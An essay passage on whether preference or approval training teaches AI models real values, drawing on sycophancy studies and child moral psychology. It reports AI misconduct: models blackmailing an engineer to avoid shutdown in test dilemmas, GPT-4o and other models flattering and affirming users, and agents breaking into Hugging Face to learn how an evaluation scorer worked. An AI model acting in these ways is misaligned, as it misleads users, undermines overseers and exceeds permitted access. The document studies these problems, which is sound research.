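A preference label records which answer someone chose but not why. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that the same choice can rest on unrelated or even conflicting reasons. For example, one rater might prefer a short answer because it is clear, and another because it leaves out something embarrassing. Sorting the choices by value can reduce this ambiguity. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) does this for 66 values. For each value, it uses a language model to estimate which answer in a pair would be preferred by a judge committed to that value alone. The accuracy of the sorting therefore depends on the language model's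 grasp of the values.

Researchers at Anthropic tested more directly how much the reasons for a behaviour matter. They trained two models on the same examples of preferences about cheese, but with different "specs", documents describing what the model should value. Each spec gave a different reason for the same preferences. For example, if the examples favoured a cheap local cheddar over an expensive imported brie, one spec might cite affordability and the other support for local producers. When asked about other subjects, such as transport and art, each model tended to express the value in its own spec. Models trained on a spec without the cheese examples did this less well.

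Models trained on the same labels therefore learned different values, depending on the reasons that came with the labels. This is an experimental counterpart to the theorems on preference data. A model that extends affordability from cheese to cars also needs some representation of affordability, which it could hardly have learned from a few choices between cheeses. It probably learned the concept in pretraining and used the spec to determine which of its existing concepts to apply. The researchers call the cheese experiment a toy demonstration.

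Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, applied a similar idea to a more serious problem. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had sometimes taken harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter version, which has the same title, explains that the company's usual training had worked for conversation but not for tasks in which the model uses tools. When the researchers repeated that training on a smaller scale, the rate of harmful actions fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

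Anthropic's researchers then trained the model on examples of good behaviour in situations similar to the test. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary on the website Clauday, reports that examples containing only the right response reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3%. It adds that a small set of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set about 28 times larger that resembled the test. In passages from *Teaching Claude Why* quoted on a discussion forum, the researchers suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning rather than just correct answers. They also report that documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about a well-behaved AI, cut harmful behaviour more than threefold, though neither was related to the test.

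These results suggest that explanations work better than bare examples for producing good behaviour in new situations. But the deliberation may have helped partly by teaching the model to think before acting. The tests also don't separate value from approval. Anthropic disapproves of blackmail, so a model that had learned to predict what Anthropic would endorse could pass them all. A better test would use cases in which the developers' verdict conflicted with their own written principles, and check which the model followed.

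Stating a value in words doesn't guarantee that training will reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model on the resulting grades. After 1,000 steps, this model agreed inappropriately with users about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played down the same values. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values sometimes reduced it. Still, grading for empathy also rewarded some unwarranted agreement.

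## What deployed assistants trained on user feedback have done

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. The updated model praised poor ideas, fed people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users at the time as 500 million. The update included a new reward based on users' own ratings, so the case shows how training on such ratings can affect a deployed assistant.

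### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considers generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how memory was used and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

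A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer about the café at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.58. If the ratings make up 50% and all the scores stay the same, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.60.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report a simpler explanation, that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

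Before the release, OpenAI had conflicting evidence. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. The company decided to trust the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

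OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which implies that the restored version had problems too.

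OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and planned an optional early testing phase for users. In its first account, it had said it was changing how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count for much more.

The people who liked the update in testing and the people who complained about it both expressed human preferences. They may have disagreed partly because praise becomes tiresome with repetition, and a thumbs-up records only the reaction to one reply. If the model acquired an approval concept from these ratings, it was probably a narrow one, closer to "this user will like this reply" than to "people will be glad to have this assistant". It may instead have learned only a habit of calling ideas brilliant,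 which would earn many of the same ratings and would also explain why the model overdid it.

OpenAI hasn't published figures on how much the new system prompt reduced GPT-4o's flattery. If it did, GPT-4o could already distinguish flattery from other answers. The same was true of the reward model that became less sycophantic when its prompt included a request for the truth.

### Affirming what users did

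The GPT-4o update was an extreme case. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a milder and more widespread form of sycophancy. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and used a language model to classify whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions or plans 49% more often than people did.

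One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, but the models affirmed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one in which someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, which included lying and forging a signature.

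The standard in the Reddit test is itself a kind of approval, the verdict of strangers who read one side of a story. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with judgments from American crowd workers, but these workers may share many of Reddit's norms. The strangers are better judges than the user in one way, because they have nothing to gain from the answer.

The researchers then studied how affirmation affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or disapproved of it. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how the affirmed participants differed from the others.

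| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | -28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | -21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | -10% |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. Yet participants rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

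They also often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This matters for the idea that developers could teach HONEST by asking raters which answer is more honest instead of which they prefer. A bystander could probably answer that question about someone else's quarrel. But if an assistant tells a man he was right to ignore his brother's calls, he may sincerely report that it was being honest with him. Raters in earlier experiments often went wrong because they lacked facts or time, which developers can supply. This man already knows more about the quarrel than anyone except his brother, and more time wouldn't remove his stake in it.

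### How far users' approval goes wrong

The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval, so they can't show whether a flattering adviser is worse than no adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this point in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their own results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. But among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot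 made people somewhat more accurate.

Participants also rated a more sycophantic version of the chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. This is compatible with what Cheng and colleagues found, because people may prefer agreement to disapproval and still dislike exaggerated agreement, as the users who complained about GPT-4o evidently did. The two studies also asked about very different things, and people may find it easier to hear that a share price might fall than that they owe a sister an apology.

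Users sometimes approve of conversations that could harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers suggest that this may reflect a weakness of short-term ratings, or that many people like to defer.

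Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appeared couldn't reflect that regret, though one collected a week later might. Other users acted on conspiracy theories Claude had confirmed, for example by ending relationships or moving house, and most still believed the theories when they described what they had done. Their later ratings would have been just as approving. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily could therefore help with the first group but not the second.

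In these cases, real users' approval did not track value. But the cases were rare, and thumbs-up ratings come only from users who choose to give them, so approval could still track value in most conversations.

### Two explanations of the same flattery

A model would flatter people who enjoy flattery if it had only an approval concept, but also if it had the concept of honesty and gave it little weight, like the dishonest car dealer. Researchers can't tell these two models apart by counting flattering answers, even in millions of conversations.

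*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of people's actions with the judgments the models expressed when replying to those people. When GPT-5 had independently judged someone to be at fault, its reply to that person implied the opposite in 40.6% of cases. The figure was 46.3% for a Llama model and 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never implied that someone was at fault after independently judging that they weren't.

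Ignorance alone can't explain the flattery in these cases, because the models could produce the less welcome verdict. This gives some support to the second explanation, but the independent verdict might itself be a prediction of what onlookers would say. The model would then be following the onlookers' approval when it judges and the user's when it replies. To rule this out, researchers would need cases where the user and the onlookers agree and are both wrong, perhaps because everyone has overlooked a detail in the story.

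Models can also learn to pursue a measure that involves no human approval. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, according to a report for the research organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Because an automatic score is not a person's approval, the incident is not evidence that those agents had an approval concept.

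### Measurements on newer models

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear change in sycophancy over time, though laboratories have reported progress on particular models. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was twice as high when users pushed back.

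Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated this kind of pressure. Claude produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution rather than user feedback. To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations that users had rated with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and in which older models had flattered the user. It had newer models continue these conversations as if the earlier replies were their own. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on subjects that the artificial conversations didn't cover.

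The improvement on other subjects is what one would expect if training had given more weight to a general representation of frankness, rather than teaching the model what to say about boyfriends. But Anthropic changed many things between the two models and says it can't attribute the improvement to this training. Claude did the grading in the study, and staff checked only a small sample.

Later Claude models have improved slightly further on Anthropic's own tests. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports figures from the company's automated audits, which score sycophancy from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, each over roughly 4,000 test conversations.

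Small differences like this depend heavily on who is grading. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for a wider range of undesirable behaviour towards users, scored Opus 5.5 at 28.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 41.2% with GPT-5.4. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, AI judges agreed poorly with people on whether an answer had accepted the user's framing of the problem. One judge, GPT-5 Mini, also matched human graders better on its own answers than on another model's. Tests run through a model's programming interface may also miss what ordinary users experience, since *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that the chat version of the same product can behave differently.

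Independent researchers have seen at least one Claude model resist a user who plainly wanted approval. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested how readily six commercial models encouraged premature decisions. Claude Opus, unlike the other five, became more cautious when the user was distressed. In one example it declined to say "yes, good choice" and raised the possibility that the user was so exhausted that they just wanted someone to agree. A model that gave each user whatever would please them at that moment wouldn't do this, but one that had learned what Anthropic's graders reward might well do it, because the graders mark down empty reassurance.

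## Whether people taught by approval learn more than what is approved

Parents praise children for sharing and scold them for hitting before the children can follow an argument about either. Many children come to think hitting is wrong even where adults allow it, which they would have no reason to think if scolding could teach them only what gets people scolded. A learner who starts with approval can therefore end up with more than a concept of what is approved, though children also learn from much besides approval.

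### Asking children what a teacher could allow

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children from about two and a half to six years old have little more than a concept of what adults punish. His student Elliot Turiel doubted this. From the 1970s on, Turiel, Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others tested children with the moral-conventional task.

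The experimenter describes an act that breaks a rule, such as pushing another child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. She then asks questions like these:

1. Is it wrong, and how bad is it?
2. Would it be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
3. Would it be all right in another school or country, or at another time?
4. Why is it wrong?

By their fourth birthday, and often earlier, most children said that hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them, and usually explained that someone got hurt. They said that chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name was wrong only if there was a rule against it. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, puts the age at which children reliably draw this distinction as low as three.

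The second question is a dissociation test. The teacher's permission changes the signal, while the pain of being hit stays the same. Asking about both kinds of act helps to separate three things a child might have learned:

| What the child has learned | Hitting, if the teacher allows it | Pyjamas at school, if the teacher allows them |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" means whatever the teacher forbids | All right | All right |
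| A fixed list of bad acts | Wrong | Wrong |
| Some rules depend on the teacher and others don't | Wrong | All right |

Most children fit the last row. This is strong evidence against Kohlberg's view, but it doesn't rule out every concept of "wrong" based on approval. A child who thought "wrong" meant "what grown-ups generally dislike" could also say that hitting was wrong no matter what one teacher said. Some versions of the task therefore ask about a place where everyone thinks the act is fine. Even then, a child might consider what her own parents would say about such a place, or guess which answer the experimenter wants.

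### Rules that hold without harm

Children sometimes also say that authority can't excuse acts that seem harmless. In traditional Arab villages in Israel, children gave most of the "moral" answers even about boys and girls bathing together and about calling a teacher by his first name. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States said that authority couldn't change certain religious rules, though they didn't apply those rules to everyone. A community can apparently teach children that a rule holds no matter what anyone permits, even if the rule doesn't protect anybody from harm.

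Turiel responded to a similar result from India by arguing that people may see harms that an outsider misses. Hindu participants there thought it seriously wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, but they also believed that this would deny his father's soul salvation. Participants may also have seen harm in an experiment by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, which tested whether strong feelings make people treat a rule as independent of authority. He described a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. Participants tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, which Nichols attributed to disgust. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether anyone was negatively affected, 71% said the other guests were.

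Judging an act wrong despite permission shows some independence from the person giving permission, but it doesn't show that the judgment is correct. The task can't distinguish a child who has noticed a real wrong from one who has learned her community's taboo especially well.

### When permission changes adults' minds

Turiel and his followers mostly asked about harms between young children. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked 1,635 adults online about a wider range of harms. In one scenario, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. In another, a sergeant physically abuses trainee commandos during simulated interrogations. Each participant judged one pair of scenarios. Six of the nine sets of scenarios compared the same act with and without a prohibition, and the other three varied the time or place.

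| Act | Said it was OK without a prohibition | Said it was OK despite a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Many participants thought it was acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago but not in 2004. Kelly and colleagues concluded that harm doesn't reliably produce the pattern of answers that Turiel's followers call moral. In most of the scenarios, answers also depended on which of the two versions came first, and the researchers weren't sure how to interpret this.

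The results don't suggest that the adults had only an approval concept. In four of the six cases, most people rejected the act even when an authority allowed it. Someone who accepts the spanking when it is legal may think the boy deserves it, and may object to the illegal spanking only because the teacher is breaking the law. That person never thought spanking was wrong in itself, so she isn't treating permission as something that makes a wrong act right. Kelly and colleagues could answer that the boy is hurt either way, so hurting someone isn't enough to make people treat a rule as independent of authority.

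Defenders of the task have other answers. The philosopher Victor Kumar argues that seriousness, generality and independence from authority need only tend to occur together, so a few exceptions are not a problem. Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin suspect that some exceptions come from poor reasoning about imaginary situations. People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. This helps explain why people condemn harmless acts, but it less obviously explains why they excuse harmful ones.

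A smaller study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker raises a different doubt. When they compared moral and conventional acts that children considered equally serious, the children no longer distinguished them in the expected way. The earlier answers might therefore partly reflect how bad an act seemed, which adults could teach by scolding more loudly for some acts than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether the task picks out moral judgments as a distinct psychological kind. Still, many young children don't decide whether it is all right to hit someone solely by whether a teacher permits it, and that more limited result is enough for the question of what approval can teach.

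### Where the distinction comes from

The main theories of how children learn this distinction all involve something besides approval, so children's ability to draw it is less encouraging evidence about training AI models on approval. Turiel thinks a child who sees another pushed off a swing connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, then works out, without an adult telling her, that people shouldn't do such things. Nichols thinks children learn the rules from parents and others but treat some rules differently because breaking them arouses strong feelings. Royzman and colleagues suggest that evolution gave people something like a built-in prohibition on harming others, which gives special status to some of the rules they learn.

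Approval plays the largest part in Nichols's theory, where it can help teach a child which acts are off limits. The child's feelings about others' suffering then explain why a teacher can't make hitting acceptable. A learner that received the same scoldings without those feelings might treat every rule as one a teacher could change, like the rule about pyjamas.

A few corrections can also teach learners about more than the corrected cases. Nichols and other colleagues have argued that people use the "size principle", from research on word learning, to work out how widely a moral rule applies. When several rules fit the examples, the principle favours the narrowest, because if a broader rule were true, it would be a coincidence that every example also fit the narrower one. In their experiments, adults who saw a few violations of an unfamiliar rule tended to generalise in this way.

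Suppose a child has been told off three times, each time for hurting someone. One rule that fits forbids hurting people and covers 10 kinds of act. Another forbids annoying adults and covers 40, including the first 10. If adults pick their examples at random from the acts a rule covers, the probability of three particular examples is (1/10)³ under the first rule and (1/40)³ under the second. The examples are therefore 64 times as probable under the rule about hurting people, so adults' disapproval alone gives the child evidence for that rule over the other.

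The calculation supports the idea that approval can teach something other than approval, but only under two conditions. The child must already be able to think about hurting people, or a rule against it wouldn't be among her options. She must also treat the three scoldings as examples of one rule. Adults also scold children for muddy shoes and shouting, and if she grouped all her scoldings together, only the broader rule would fit them. The adults in the experiments already had many moral concepts to choose from, so the results can't show how someone acquires a first moral concept.

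### People with less distress at others' pain

Psychopathy offers a rough test of whether scolding is enough. Psychopaths seem able to understand their society's rules, but they feel little guilt or empathy. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the moral-conventional task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopaths answered much as other adults do, but the psychopaths treated moral and conventional violations alike.

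Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts and know only that certain acts are against the rules. If so, psychopaths should say that those acts would be fine if the rules allowed them. But Levy points out that the prisoners tested made the opposite mistake. They tended to say that every act would be wrong whoever allowed it, like a child with a fixed list of bad acts. Perhaps they couldn't distinguish moral wrongs from mere rule-breaking. Or perhaps they wanted to look reformed and thought it safest to condemn everything, in which case their answers mostly reflect a wish for approval and are poor evidence of their concepts.

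Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made that strategy less useful by giving 109 offenders a forced choice between the two categories, so they could no longer condemn everything. Offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but some components of the score did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

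The later study is much larger, and it weakens the case that someone without normal distress can't learn the distinction. However, an offender could do well on a forced choice by knowing which acts other people consider wrong regardless of the rules. He would then be using "wrong" accurately in the inverted-commas sense, but might still see nothing bad about the acts. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* similarly argues that the standard dilemmas in this field test abstract principles and not how people judge acts that cause distress.

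People can also know what is right without doing it. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* describes research in which psychopathic offenders made the same judgments about moral dilemmas as other offenders and healthy adults. The researchers suggested that psychopaths know what society considers right and wrong but don't act accordingly. If so, distress at other people's pain may matter more for caring about the difference between right and wrong than for recognizing it.

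### What children have that a model may lack

A child who hits her brother hears her mother's "No!" and also sees him cry. She may feel upset about it, and she knows from experience how being hit feels. Her mother tells her why she shouldn't do it, and the child can argue that he started it. When her mother scolds her unfairly, the child often knows it, because the scolding isn't her only information about what happened.

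In ordinary preference training, a language model receives the rater's choice and usually nothing about what happened afterwards. If a user sends his sister a cruel letter that the model helped to write, the model doesn't see how she reacts. Pretraining partly makes up for this, since people have written a great deal about being hurt and why it was unfair, and a developer can add reasons to the training. But a model that used these sources to learn the concept CRUEL would be learning from more than approval, as a child does. The child's success therefore doesn't show that approval alone would have been enough.

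### Approval as part of the learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that approval affects people differently from a reward that someone else hands out. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with built-in rewards, such as those for eating when hungry, and proposes that one of them is what he calls Approval Reward. Roughly, he thinks that when a woman and her friend Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other, Zoe's pleasure makes the woman feel good and Zoe's displeasure makes her feel bad. He thinks the same reward then carries over to times when Zoe is absent and the woman only imagines what Zoe would think.

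This would explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. It would also explain many of their desires about their own desires, since according to Byrnes, people mostly want to have desires their friends and heroes would admire. If David Lewis was also right that valuing something is wanting to want it, approval helps produce human valuing as well as providing evidence about what is valuable.

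Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He expects the robot to come to want to be noticed following the rules, and to cheat when it could do so unseen. The owner can reward only behaviour she observes, whereas a person's Approval Reward also responds to that person's own thoughts. Byrnes says that almost all reward functions in the reinforcement learning literature are like the owner's button. Preference training usually is too, because the reward model scores the answer, not what the assistant would think of itself for giving it.

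He thinks present-day language models get most of their abilities from imitating people, so they also show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. He takes no side on whether this will last as the models become more capable. He predicts more firmly that future systems built mainly on reinforcement learning will lack Approval Reward unless their programmers deliberately put it in. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and he has doubts about whether it would work.

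One reader objected that the idea is too loosely defined to test. Byrnes uses it to explain why someone saves up for a car (she feels proud of her plan now, before she has the car), but the reader thought other motives explain this better. The reader also couldn't tell what the theory predicts that its rivals don't. Another commenter pointed out that approval affects people only if they care about whoever is giving it. People don't care what a bird thinks of their lunch, for example, and an AI system might regard people in the same way. Byrnes replied that this would depend on how programmers built the system.

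Even if Byrnes is right about people, his account explains private rule-following better than it explains the children's answers about hitting. On his account, a boy whose heroes admired cruelty would be proud of being cruel, even when alone. Something else has to explain why a child would reject a rule that everyone around her accepted. Byrnes proposes a separate reward for other people's well-being, which he calls Sympathy Reward, and he thinks both this and the reward for approval are very weak in sociopaths. So on his account too, approval isn't the only thing that makes ordinary people moral.

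### Putting the permission question to language models

Two studies from 2026 come close to giving language models the children's test. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) had two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rate how wrong various acts were after a conversation that suggested the user had one of twenty roles. The ratings of the same act varied systematically with the role. The models may have been adjusting their ratings to please the user, but a role can also suggest different circumstances, since killing may mean something different to a soldier than to a nurse. The study limits its findings to these models and roles, and the models were not asked whether anyone's permission would make an act acceptable.

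*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) applies Turiel's distinction to the internal components of 14 models. It replaces the activity of particular components and tests whether those that change moral answers matter more for moral judgments than for other judgments about rules. It also tests whether the effect depends on a moral word in the prompt. These tests are useful because a model asked about permission might answer correctly by reacting to the word "wrong" or "hitting" and ignoring what the teacher said.

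If a model said that hitting would still be wrong with the teacher's permission, its answer would match a four-year-old's but be much weaker evidence about approval training. People have often written that permission doesn't excuse cruelty, and psychologists have published this question along with the usual answers. The experiments on unlabelled moral claims showed that pretrained models can already predict many moral verdicts before anyone rates their answers. A wrong answer would also be hard to interpret, because developers train assistants to accept many of a user's stipulations, and a model might treat "the teacher allows it" as one of them.

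A better test would use acts that people have rarely written about and compare the same model before and after preference training. For example, a boy on a school trip might switch off the bedside lamp of a girl who is afraid of the dark. Another child might leave a lamp on after nine in an empty room, which only breaks a rule. The experimenter would tell the model that the teacher allows both and ask whether either is wrong. If the model distinguished the two only after preference training, the ratings would have helped teach it the distinction. But the experimenter would have to test the earlier version in several ways, because pretrained models often do badly on direct questions about things they have learned.
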